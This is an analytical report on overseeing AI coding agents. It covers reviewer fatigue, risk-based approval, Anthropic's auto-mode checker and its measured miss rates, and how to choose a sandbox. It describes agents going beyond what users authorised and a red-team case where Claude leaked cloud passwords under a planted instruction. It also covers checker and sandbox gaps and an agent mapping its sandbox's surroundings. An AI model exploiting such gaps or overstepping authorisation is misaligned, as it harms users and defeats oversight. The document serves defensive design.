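Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing an agent damages the abilities that oversight needs. Approval fatigue sets in within a session. Over months or years, people who hand their work to an agent also get less practice at it, so they gradually lose the skill to judge whether the agent has done it well. Bainbridge made a similar point about plant operators, and worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators and that the next generation wouldn't have those skills.

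Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that older machines didn't have. AI developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well, and train the next version accordingly. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will favour agents that produce more work like that, and their work will become harder to review even if no developer intended this.

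Anthropic's data fit the claimed decline within a session, but the evidence for the loss of skill is less direct. Mitchell and colleagues rely on research into other kinds of automation, self-reports, and early evidence from people who wrote essays with AI. A direct test would follow the same reviewers of agents for months and measure what they catch. The feedback loop is still a hypothesis about what happens if developers train on approvals without checking their quality.

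Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a plan that the user has to keep in mind. They also think agents change too fast for users to get used to them. Better explanations and logs would surely help, but someone has to read them with the same limited attention, and a fluent explanation can lead people to trust the agent more than they should.

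### A model of a tiring reviewer

The warning in *Oversight Has a Capacity* about too many approval requests rests on a formula for the probability r that a reviewer catches a dangerous action when ℓ requests have already come in:

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests they can handle without error. After that, r drops by a fixed amount (the slope) with each request until it reaches a minimum, r_min. The paper sets the slope to 0.02 and r_min to 0.2, so a reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every danger up to request 25, 60% at request 45, and 20% from request 65 onwards.

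The paper applies this to 125 actions of the kind coding agents take, most of them hard to judge. A program gives each action a risk score, sends those above a threshold to the reviewer and lets the rest run. A dangerous action can get through because the program allowed it or because a tired reviewer missed it. Lowering the threshold means the program allows fewer dangerous actions, but the reviewer has more to check and tires sooner.

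| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to send for review | Danger missed at that share | Danger missed if everything goes to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches the most danger when sent about two thirds of the actions. Sending all of them raises the share of danger missed from 42% to 57%.

This is a simulation, and its result follows from the fatigue that the formula assumes. Suppose the reviewer sees all 125 actions and the dangerous ones are spread evenly among them. At a capacity of 25, the formula alone then gives an average miss rate of about 52%. (The paper's 57% is somewhat higher, probably because more of the dangerous actions came late in the sequence.)

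The assumptions are also too optimistic in one respect and too pessimistic in another. *Oversight Has a Capacity* starts with a perfect reviewer, which the paper acknowledges is optimistic, and Anthropic's testers missed most dangers even when fresh. But the modelled reviewer never recovers, even after a break, because the count of requests only goes up. The company therefore shouldn't take 64% as the right share to review.

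Deciding what should count as dangerous is also difficult. In the simulation, the author decided which actions were dangerous. As a check, the author had an AI model label the same actions in three roles: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and a strict compliance officer. Agreement among the three, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45.

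The reviewers were not human, and their roles strongly encouraged disagreement, so the number is weak evidence about people. But real engineers surely disagree about some actions, such as whether an agent may install an unfamiliar package. If the company counted every approval of a disputed action as a miss, it would partly be measuring differences of opinion. A planted request should be one that everyone at the company agrees a reviewer must stop.

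### Testing and supporting reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies:

- Friction at important moments, for example by having reviewers record their own decision before they see what the agent recommends.
- Fewer and better-designed decisions, with related actions grouped together and automatic checks for anything that doesn't need judgement.
- Monitoring of the review itself, including how long it takes and how often reviewers disagree or ask for more information.
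- Training in how to evaluate an agent's work, together with regular practice at doing the work without AI.
- Breaks, rotation between tasks and shared shifts.
- Reviewers who have the right expertise, don't benefit from the approval and have no output targets that reward them for reading less.

Most of these are plausible, but they address different causes. Breaks and rotation should help with the decline during a session, but they would do little for reviewers who never read the requests closely. Friction seems more promising for those reviewers, though every extra question slows the queue, and Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce their overreliance on AI.

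They also recommend planting known errors, which they call canaries, to see whether reviewers catch them. A reviewer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or further training. The company could follow Anthropic's method and swap only the text of an approval prompt, so that nothing happens if someone approves it. To test reviewers of finished code, it could plant a faulty change that passes all the tests, then withdraw it before release.

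Such tests can also do harm. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may later use the data to judge performance. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the canaries instead of reading more carefully. Bainbridge considered a related method, artificially raising the machine's failure rate to keep operators alert, and called it a mistake because they would stop trusting the machine. The company can reduce these risks by telling reviewers in advance that there will be tests, but not when, and by revealing each test immediately afterwards.

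The tests must also be rare. A reviewer who meets a planted danger every ten minutes will start to expect them and do better than usual. With one test a day, a reviewer who handles 144 requests an hour would see more than 1,100 other requests that day. But at that rate, two reviewers would need ten working days to get through 20 planted requests, and if they stopped 18 of them, their true catch rate could still be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The company would need about 20 more planted requests to compare mornings with afternoons. It should also count how many safe requests its reviewers reject, since someone who rejects everything would pass every test.

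If a reviewer catches few dangerous commands, adding a second may not help much. Two reviewers who each stop 13.6% of dangerous commands, and whose misses are independent, would together stop only about 25%. They would stop fewer if they tended to miss the same commands.

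## Choosing which decisions still need a person

If a second reviewer adds so little, the company will gain more by asking its reviewers fewer, better-chosen questions. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a guidance page from Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends that agents pause only where a person's judgement would change what happens. If a reviewer would approve a request whatever it contained, asking them only adds delay.

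### Sorting actions

The company can sort its agents' actions with three questions:

1. Can anyone undo the action? Someone has to notice the mistake in time and have a way to reverse it that has worked before.
2. How far do its effects reach? They may stay inside the sandbox, touch systems that the whole company uses, or affect customers and strangers.
3. Does a person know something the system doesn't? An engineer may remember that a large customer relies on an odd feature, although nobody ever wrote this down.

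If someone can undo an action and its effects stay inside the sandbox, the agent should go ahead, and a person can review the result later. Any other action should wait for approval from someone who knows more about the case than whoever wrote the rules. If there is no such person, a fixed rule should allow or block the action, since a reviewer would only click through the prompt without adding any judgment. An action that is hard to reverse and could harm many customers at once also needs a second person's approval.

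People can't always put what they know into the agent's instructions beforehand. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) studied people checking an agent's work and found that their standards for a correct result were subjective and changed over time.

The company should sort actions by their effects, because the text of a command doesn't always show what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine command that deletes old build files and rebuilds a program. In one project it deletes only files that the computer can regenerate, but in another, a different build script makes it delete the source code and its history. If nobody can tell what a command will do, the company should try it on a copy of the project first or assume the worst plausible effect.

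It may also be possible to make an action easier to undo. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts, dry runs and recycle bins where the task allows them. For example, a draft email harms nobody until someone sends it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if the agent acts first and asks afterwards, the person gets a notification but has no control.

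AWS advises against using a language model to sort actions by risk if it reads the same untrusted material as the agent, because planted text could cause it to rate a request as low-risk. Ordinary software should apply the rules, and it can also move an action to a stricter level if the agent requests it at an unusual hour or unusually often.

People who write rules for an agent may choose "ask me" for every hard case. In Yan's experiment, participants who wrote standing rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but did not reliably save time once the time spent writing rules was included. The company could guard against overusing "ask" by permitting it only where someone can name what the reviewer is supposed to know.

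### Eight actions at the bug-fixing company

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Reach | What a person may know | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | Yes, by resetting the sandbox | Sandbox | Nothing | No approval |
| Edit a source file | Yes, from the version history | Sandbox | What the program should do | Review of the finished change |
| Delete a failing test | Yes, from the version history | Sandbox | Why a colleague wrote the test | Review of the finished change, with a flag on the deletion |
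| Open a documentation page | No, the request has left | An outside server | Usually nothing | Fixed rule |
| Add a new package | Mostly, until release | Sandbox, then customers | Whether the company trusts its makers | One person, before installation |
| Reply to a customer | No | One customer | The history with that customer | One person approves a draft |
| Alter the live customer database | Only from a backup that works | Every customer | What else depends on the data | Two people |
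| Release code to customers | Partly | Every customer | Promises, timing and known risks | Two people |

Deleting a test is as easy to reverse as any other edit, but only if somebody notices, so it needs a flag. A release is only partly reversible because the company can bring back the old version but can't undo what the new one did to customers.

AWS suggests a stricter baseline, in which agents can read without approval but low-risk writes require one reviewer. For agents that edit files all day, this would bring back most of the approval prompts, which the version history makes unnecessary.

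Suppose ten agents together make 300 requests an hour and fixing a bug takes about 60 actions, so they fix five bugs an hour. If each fix ends with a reply to a customer and every fifth fix needs a new package, six actions an hour still need approval beforehand. Approving them takes ten minutes, at one minute per reply and five per package. That leaves a single reviewer 50 minutes for five finished changes, or ten minutes each, less any time spent on releases or database work. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that reading finished code will take up most of the reviewers' time once the routine prompts are gone.

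The company also has to decide what happens to a request when the right reviewer is unavailable. AWS recommends a time limit, after which the request goes to someone else or the system blocks it. Reviewers may approve a routine operation once for all future cases, but AWS recommends that each standing approval name a specific command or resource and be easy to revoke.

### What each form of review catches

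Forms of review differ mainly in what they let a person see. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of oversight strategies in which the choice of strategy had more effect on how many problem actions people encountered than on how well they corrected them.

| Form of review | Catches | Misses | Cost in attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a plan | A wrong goal or approach, before work starts | Mistakes in carrying out the plan, and departures from it | A few minutes per task |
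| Approving single actions | A visibly wrong command, before it runs | Harm that builds up over several ordinary steps | Seconds per request, but hundreds of requests |
| Reviewing finished work | Faults in the result | Hidden defects, and anything the agent has already sent or destroyed | Often ten minutes or more per change |
| Sampling logs | Habits that recur across many tasks | Most rare events | As much as the company chooses to spend |
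| Requiring two people | One reviewer's slip or bad motive | Whatever neither person can see | At least double |

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes that a person who approves a plan can't catch a wrong detail in a later command. An agent with an approved plan to "remove the old test data" may still name the wrong folder. A person who approves each action might notice the folder, but could also approve sixty commands that each look sensible and together make the wrong repair. For most bugs, reviewing plans seems the better use of limited attention, especially since users already reject plans far more often than they reject permission prompts. The sandbox and the fixed rules then have to contain the mistakes that the plan doesn't show.

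Approving actions one at a time also fails when the evidence against an action lies in earlier steps. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, imagine a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a report that contains the raw invoices. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only the request would have no reason to refuse it.

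Reviewers of finished work can look back over those steps, but a complete record is tiring to read. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes stop reading the agent's reasoning early or skip it because they are short of time, tired or faced with too much of it. Better presentation may not help enough. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* also describes three user studies in which an interface meant to help people find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy. Dissanayake and colleagues found, in work on hidden defects, that confidence is a poor guide to where a closer look is needed. A reviewer could do better by deciding, before opening the change, what evidence would show that the bug is still there.

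Sampling logs works well for finding common faults but badly for finding rare ones. If a share q of actions has a certain fault, a random sample of m actions includes at least one example with probability 1 − (1 − q)^m. A reviewer who reads 100 randomly chosen actions will almost certainly come across a fault that affects one action in twenty, but has less than a 10% chance of coming across one that affects one in a thousand. To catch a fault that is in the sample, the reviewer must also recognise it on sight.

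Two people should check different things. For a release, one could read the code while the other checks that the company can restore the previous version.

### How an automated checker replaces prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated checker that reviews actions the user would otherwise have to approve. Actions that can't change anything run without a check, as do edits to project files, which the user can undo through version history. The checker compares all other actions with a list of dangerous types and with what the user asked for.

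The checker sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approval. It also doesn't see the files and web pages the agent has read, which keeps instructions planted in them away from it. As a result, it sometimes lacks context. If the agent names a job to cancel, the checker may be unable to tell whether the agent looked the name up or made it up.

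A quick first stage gives a yes or no, with a bias towards blocking, and a slower second stage reasons about whatever the first flagged. When the checker blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer alternative. A person hears about the blocks only after three in a row or twenty in a session.

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that the checker had blocked 0.4% of safe actions in a sample of 10,000 from its employees' work. The checker had also missed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. The quick stage alone would have missed only 6.6% of these but blocked 8.5% of safe actions. Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for far fewer interruptions. Because there were only 52 overeager actions, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

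At the bug-fixing company, 300 requests an hour add up to 2,400 in a working day. If one in a thousand is dangerous, a checker with these rates would stop about two dangerous actions a day and ten safe ones. Most of its alarms would be false, but after each one the agent would usually make another attempt without needing a person's attention.

### Why one test found 17% and another 81%

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent test of the checker, in which 81% of the actions that should have been blocked went through. The researchers gave the agent 128 deliberately ambiguous instructions, each for one of four maintenance tasks, and it took 253 actions that changed something. The instructions varied in how precisely the user named the target, how much the action could affect and how high the stakes were.

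Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the overall counts. Together with the paper's percentages, they yield this breakdown:

| | Checker examined it | Skipped the checker by design | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised, blocked | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| Unauthorised, allowed | 64 | 51 | 115 |
| Authorised, blocked | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| Authorised, allowed | 47 | 42 | 89 |

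Part of the gap arises because Ji and colleagues counted actions that the checker never examined as misses. That is reasonable for a user who wants to know whether the whole system is safe. Without those actions, the miss rate is 64 out of 91, or 70%.

Most of the gap probably comes from the choice of cases. Anthropic's 52 cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or it had been flagged afterwards, so the sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed. Ji and colleagues wrote their instructions so that permitted and forbidden targets were close together. If a checker misses 10% of clear cases and 70% of ambiguous ones, it will miss 17% overall when about one case in eight is ambiguous, and 70% when all of them are.

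Both results also indicate that the checker is weak at judging what the user has consented to. Anthropic says that in most of the misses it examined, the checker had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had consented to. The independent test consists almost entirely of questions about consent. Its reference answers are open to some dispute, because a Claude model labelled which actions the user had authorised and people then verified the labels.

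Ji and colleagues attribute the difference between the two percentages to a different workload, so neither is a general miss rate. In their test the checker also blocked 20% of the authorised actions, which at the bug-fixing company would mean about 475 needless blocks a day. Ordinary work is clearly easier for the checker than that test. But 17% may be too optimistic for a company whose instructions are often vague. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that the checker may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous.

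Other checkers' scores also depend on the test. Wu, Chen and colleagues compared six existing systems on two benchmarks. Harm occurred in 15% to 21% of tasks on one benchmark and in 35% to 94% on the other, where the harm lay in a tool that the command started and not in the command's text. Every dangerous task in the second benchmark has a safe twin with the same request and command. Checkers that judged only the text tended to block both twins, so a high catch rate alone doesn't show that a checker can tell dangerous tasks from safe ones.

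Their own system, Caper, runs each command in a sandbox without network access, shows an AI model what changed, and then keeps or reverses the result. Harm fell to 6.7% and 7.8% of tasks on the two benchmarks, and Caper blocked only 1% of the safe twins. Caper can check and reverse only effects that stay inside the sandbox, so it would help with a build command but not with a reply to a customer.

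### Better checkers or better screens

Anthropic says automated checks are safer than the habitual approvals they replace, and its study of 1,053 testers supports that. The company first made auto mode the default for some plans and has since extended this to every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). But Anthropic itself called the switch "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action.

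Some of the newer evidence for auto mode is also weaker than it looks. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against its latest models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against the same models without auto mode, so the test can't show that the checker adds much. A two-week exercise with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, is more informative. After changes to the checker, its miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

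Hossain and colleagues would rather repair the prompt. Their redesigned screen repeats the user's original restriction, shows exactly what the agent is about to do, and says in one sentence what the action would accomplish together with the earlier steps. They had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, on one of four screens:

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
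|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Restriction and full log in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Redesigned screen | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The redesign more than halved unsafe approvals compared with the ordinary prompt, but took twice as long. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, because the redesign's advantage over a log containing the same facts was about 8 percentage points after adjustment and could be due to chance. The statements on the screen were also guaranteed to be correct. In a separate test, the software that has to produce them detected 89% of violations, and reviewers can't act on a consequence that the screen leaves out.

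At 33 seconds each, 300 requests an hour would need almost three full-time reviewers. For the six approvals that remain after sorting, the extra 17 seconds per approval hardly matter. The redesigned screen therefore suits the few decisions where a person has relevant knowledge, and the checker suits the rest. This also gives people the decisions the checker handles worst, since both known tests suggest that it is poor at identifying what the user meant.

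Willison accepts that approval fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. Checkers and screens can't replace that restriction because they sometimes fail.

We can't tell from the existing studies whether people with a good screen would catch more than a checker would. Hossain and colleagues didn't compare their volunteers with a checker, and half the requests the volunteers saw were dangerous. Anthropic's testers saw only ordinary prompts.

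A decisive experiment would follow engineers in their own work for several weeks. One group would review every action through ordinary approval prompts, and another would see only the decisions selected for human review, on the redesigned screen. An outside tester would plant one harmless imitation of a dangerous request per person per day, including ambiguous ones, and put the same requests to the checker. With 25 engineers in each group, 20 working days would give 500 tests per group, enough to detect a difference of ten percentage points unless the engineers varied widely. The tester would also need to plant safe requests that closely resemble the dangerous ones, to see whether anyone caught more dangerous requests only by refusing more requests overall.

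If the second group still beat the checker in the final week, companies would have good reason to keep people in those decisions. If the second group's catch rate had fallen to the first group's, Anthropic would be right about more than habitual clicking, and the remaining approvals would mostly be a formality.

### What the law and the experts ask for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. It doesn't require a person to approve every action. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, so a reviewer who routinely clicks "approve" would be poor evidence of compliance. For certain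 uses of remote biometric identification, the Act generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. An agent that fixes bugs is probably not a high-risk system, but one that ranks job applicants would be.

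The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report on agents. The companion report says that as agents take on longer chains of actions, "it becomes impossible for humans to approve each action". That is slightly too strong, since a company can hire more reviewers or run fewer agents, but the approvals would be worth little. The report instead recommends human decisions at defined points, based on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, combined with live monitoring, batch review and help from AI.

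It also recommends relaxing approval as an agent proves reliable. To judge that reliability, the bug-fixing company would need to know how often its reviewers had good reason to refuse. A long run of approvals isn't enough, because it could also come from tired reviewers approving requests they should have refused. For example, before the company stops requiring approval for new packages, it could have a second engineer re-examine a sample of past approvals without seeing the first decision.

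## Choosing the kind of sandbox

The company can drop most approvals only if a sandbox confines the actions that run without approval. It can choose from five kinds of sandbox, which differ mainly in how much the agent's programs still share with the computers around them.

### What each kind still shares

Programs rely on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files, start other programs and use the network. Sandboxes built from operating-system restrictions or containers run the agent's programs on the same kernel as everything else on the computer, so a kernel flaw may let those programs escape. Other kinds of sandbox share less with the rest of the computer but usually add more overhead.

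| Kind | Still shared with the outside | What must be sound |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions | The kernel, and every file the rules don't hide | The kernel and the rules |
| Container | The kernel, and any folder someone connects | The kernel and the container's settings |
| Virtual machine | The physical computer, and any folder someone connects | The software that runs the virtual machine |
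| Separate computer | The network, and any accounts the agent can use | The network rules and the limits on those accounts |
| Air-gapped computer | Only what people carry in and out | Those people and their checks |

Operating-system restrictions are rules that the kernel applies to one program and everything it starts. Claude Code uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. These restrictions take little effort to set up, and an earlier edition of Anthropic's *Sandboxing* described the slowdown as minimal, though some file operations may be slightly slower. Some common developer tools don't work inside the sandbox, so someone has to adjust them or let them run outside it.

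That edition also described two defaults that a buyer should check for in any product. If the sandbox couldn't start, Claude Code showed a warning and ran commands without it. If the sandbox blocked a command, the agent could ask the user to let the command run outside it, and a tired reviewer might approve without thinking. A company could turn off both defaults.

A container gives a group of programs its own view of the files, the network and the other programs running. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* rates the slowdown as low and the strength of the isolation as "setup dependent", because someone has to remove unneeded privileges and decide which folders to connect. An add-on called gVisor intercepts most of the programs' requests to the kernel and handles them itself, so hostile code would have to defeat gVisor before it could attack the kernel. Pure calculation runs at about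 full speed under gVisor, but work that constantly opens and closes files can be 10 to 200 times slower.

Suppose a test run at the company takes 60 seconds, including six seconds opening and closing files. If those file operations become ten times slower, the run takes just under two minutes, and if they become 200 times slower, it takes about 21 minutes. The company should time its own tests before it commits to gVisor.

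A virtual machine behaves like a complete computer with its own kernel. The software that runs it, called a hypervisor, uses processor features to keep it separate from the host, the real computer underneath. Anthropic rates the slowdown as high in general, but Firecracker, which runs stripped-down virtual machines, can start one in under 125 milliseconds. Anthropic also warns that virtual machines aren't automatically safer than gVisor, since hypervisors can have flaws too. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities, offers a virtual machine option for high-risk tests.

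Virtual machines can also be difficult to manage. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the first version of Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work, which ran entirely in a virtual machine on the user's computer. Any failure at start-up made the whole product unusable. Customers' security software also couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can now retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

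A separate computer runs at full speed, but somebody has to buy it, update it and keep it off networks it doesn't need. It protects an engineer's laptop from a kernel flaw, but it doesn't protect a customer database that the agent can reach with a password. The company could also rent an isolated environment. Claude Code's cloud sessions, for example, run in virtual machines on hardware that Anthropic manages, so a company that uses them has to trust Anthropic's setup instead of its own.

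An air-gapped computer takes the most work, since the model has to run on site and staff have to bring in even software packages by hand. There may not be a proven product for anything between an air gap and a networked sandbox. *Secure AI infrastructure*, a UK government call for information, lists controlled information flow between more and less trusted systems as a research area for AI.

An agent inside a sandbox can also learn about the sandbox's surroundings. AISI cut one sandbox off from outside networks, apart from internal proxies (programs that pass requests on to other computers), and told an OpenClaw agent to explore. The agent worked out the operator's full name, the organisation's name and part of its cloud infrastructure.

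For the ten bug-fixing agents, a small virtual machine for each bug seems the best choice. The agents read text and install packages from strangers, mostly unsupervised, and a start-up delay of a fraction of a second hardly matters in a repair of 60 actions. The company can destroy each machine when the fix is finished. Dartmouth's *Securing Agentic Workflows* (2026) recommends either doing this or wiping and rebuilding machines on a regular schedule, and reviewing the controls whenever the tools change. Operating-system restrictions are probably enough for an engineer who works with one agent on her own laptop and follows what it does.

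The company's first choice of sandbox doesn't have to be final. Kubernetes' *Build Agents in a Safer Environment* presents a system for running many sandboxes that lets users choose the isolation method separately. The company could start with gVisor and later switch to Kata Containers, which puts each container in a small virtual machine.

### Why file and network limits need each other

To leak a secret, an agent has to read it and then send it out. A sandbox has to limit both steps because each limit depends on the other, as Anthropic stressed in its October 2025 account of Claude Code's sandbox.

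Claude Code's sandboxed commands can reach the internet only through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks the requested domain. This network limit also requires limits on which files the agent can edit. Otherwise, the agent could change a file that an unsandboxed program loads later, and that program would have the network access that the agent lacks. This can happen even if the sandbox looks sensibly configured. Anthropic warns in *Choose a sandbox environment* that some of the folders Claude Code needs to write to also hold settings that it loads at the next launch. Anthropic advises users to block writes to those settings and to review every writable folder after an unattended run.

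A sandbox needs to limit both the files an agent can read and the network destinations it can reach. The company can hide its passwords from the ten agents, but not the source code they are supposed to fix, so only a network limit can stop the code from leaving. The network limit isn't enough on its own, because data can still leave through a permitted destination such as the package server, so the company also needs file limits to keep the passwords out of the sandbox.

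Limits on files and the network matter most when the model's own judgement fails. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included an instruction to send cloud passwords to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that only these limits would have prevented the leak, because the instruction came from the user and the model had no reason to suspect it. All 25 runs used the same prompt, so they don't show how often Claude would fall for other tricks.

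### What 84% fewer prompts is worth

With both limits in place, Claude Code can run commands inside the sandbox without asking. Anthropic reports that this reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. The same reduction would cut the bug-fixing company's requests from 300 an hour to 48. At 20 seconds each, those would take 16 minutes to review, and a single reviewer's utilisation would drop from 1.67 to 0.27.

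That is probably too optimistic, because the remaining requests will be harder. Most will concern something outside the sandbox, such as an unfamiliar server. If each takes a minute instead of 20 seconds, 48 requests take 48 minutes and utilisation is back at 0.8. One reviewer could still handle them, but would have little time left to read finished code.

The 84% also measures the reduction in prompts, not in harm. Switching off every prompt would give a 100% reduction. Anthropic wrote that sandboxing "safely" reduces prompts, but it didn't publish the number of users, the period, or how many harmful actions occurred with and without the sandbox. Its later account of containment repeats the figure without adding any of these. Anthropic's employees may also do work that is better suited to a sandbox than other people's work.

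Fewer prompts may at least delay approval fatigue. Anthropic's testers did worst after their first 50 requests. A reviewer reaches that point in about 17 minutes at 180 requests an hour, and in just over an hour at 48. But even when they were fresh, the testers missed most of the dangers.

### Parts of the agent left outside

A sandbox for an agent's commands may not contain the rest of the agent, though people often assume it does. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. The tools that read and edit files run on the host, where permission rules limit them. Hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments) and MCP servers (connectors that link the agent to services such as a bug tracker) also run on the host, and the sandbox doesn't restrict them.

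Anthropic documents this and says the built-in sandbox isn't enough by itself for fully unattended runs. For those, it recommends a container, a virtual machine or its sandbox runtime, which applies operating-system restrictions to the entire agent. Parts left outside the built-in sandbox are a risk because coding agents run tools with the user's permissions, as NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out. If a planted instruction gets the agent to misuse an unsandboxed connector, the connector may be able to do anything the user can.

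To find such gaps, the company can go through the agent's tools one at a time and write down which program carries out each one, on which computer and under whose account. It should then add everything that runs without the agent asking for it, and every place that holds a password. For two possible setups, the list might begin like this:

| Component | Built-in sandbox for commands | Whole agent in a virtual machine |
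|---|---|---|
| Shell commands | Inside | Inside |
| File tools | Outside, under permission rules | Inside |
| Hooks | Outside, without limits | Inside |
| Connector to the bug tracker | Outside, without limits | Inside |
| Program that runs the agent's loop | Outside | Inside |
| Proxy that checks network requests | Outside on purpose | Outside on purpose |
| Bug tracker's database | On its own server | On its own server |
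| AI model | On the vendor's servers | On the vendor's servers |

For every component outside the sandbox, someone should write down what else limits it. The proxy belongs outside because the agent could tamper with it if it were inside. The database stays outside in either setup, so the company has to limit what the connector's account can change there. If nothing limits a component, the company should move it inside or take away its access.

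It can be better to keep some parts of an agent system outside the sandbox. After the start-up failures in Cowork, Anthropic moved the program that runs the agent's loop out of the virtual machine, so that the agent could still answer the user and help with the fault. It also moved local connectors out, partly because some have to work with other programs on the computer. Anthropic says that moving the loop had minimal security impact, because the code the agent runs is still inside the virtual machine. AISI also keeps its controlling program outside the sandbox and sends commands in from there, which keeps control of the test out of the agent's reach.

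A controlling program outside the sandbox has powers that the agent lacks, and it handles text that comes from the agent. Anthropic points out that in the original Cowork design, nothing outside the virtual machine could grant an exception. In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to enforce the limits, and a persuasive planted instruction or a careless click can lead it to run something without the limits. AISI is considering a related risk, that an agent might attack the controlling program through the output it sends back. An outside controller therefore seems acceptable if it can only pass commands into the sandbox, but much riskier if it can also lift the limits.

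### A scale from 0 to 4

Two products may both claim to block network access and mean quite different things by it. George Fahmy's *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* (2026) proposes a score from 0 to 4 for how hard a limit is to get around. Each sandbox gets a separate score in seven areas: separation from the host, use of memory and other resources, files, network, passwords, permitted operations, and logs. For the network, the levels look like this:

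| Score | Who or what enforces the limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Open access |
| 1 | The program itself, which can ignore the limit | A setting that tells programs to use a proxy |
| 2 | Separate software, which the operator can reconfigure | Rules that redirect all traffic to a proxy |
| 3 | The kernel, and nobody can loosen the limit during the session | A filter in the kernel |
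| 4 | The structure of the sandbox | No network device at all |

The step from 1 to 2 is the most useful part of the scale. The same proxy can score 1 or 2, depending on whether programs can bypass it. A bypass isn't necessarily malicious, since some ordinary programs ignore proxy settings and connect directly, according to Anthropic.

The scores themselves deserve less trust, partly because one of the 26 products Fahmy scored is Warden, made by Stakpak, and he describes himself as Stakpak's founder and chief executive. The GitHub account that hosts the taxonomy, kajogo777, also belongs to Stakpak's founder. Fahmy uses Warden as an example of how to fill the gaps in another product. He marks the taxonomy as version 1.0, "pending community review".

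The scale's main outside promoter seems to be the chief executive of Coder, a company that sells development environments. The executive's opinion piece in TechRadar, *The AI escape is a red herring*, concedes that nearly all the scores come from reading documentation, not hands-on tests. Fahmy offers a program that tests a sandbox from inside, but its instructions list known faults, including that it can wrongly report that some virtual machines provide no isolation. Nobody appears to have shown that sandboxes with higher scores are more secure.

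Some of the published scores also seem to conflict with the rules in the scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*. Under those rules, any option that lets a program bypass the limits caps the score at 1. Claude Code has had such an option, yet it gets a 3 for files and network. The 3 may be fair for a company that has switched the option off, since the guide scores what a product can do when configured well. But a single score for files also obscures that Claude Code's file tools are outside the kernel's restrictions.

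The same problem affects the rule for combining products, which takes the higher score in each area. If one product encloses the commands and another encloses the connectors, the combined score may describe protection that neither the commands nor the connectors have.

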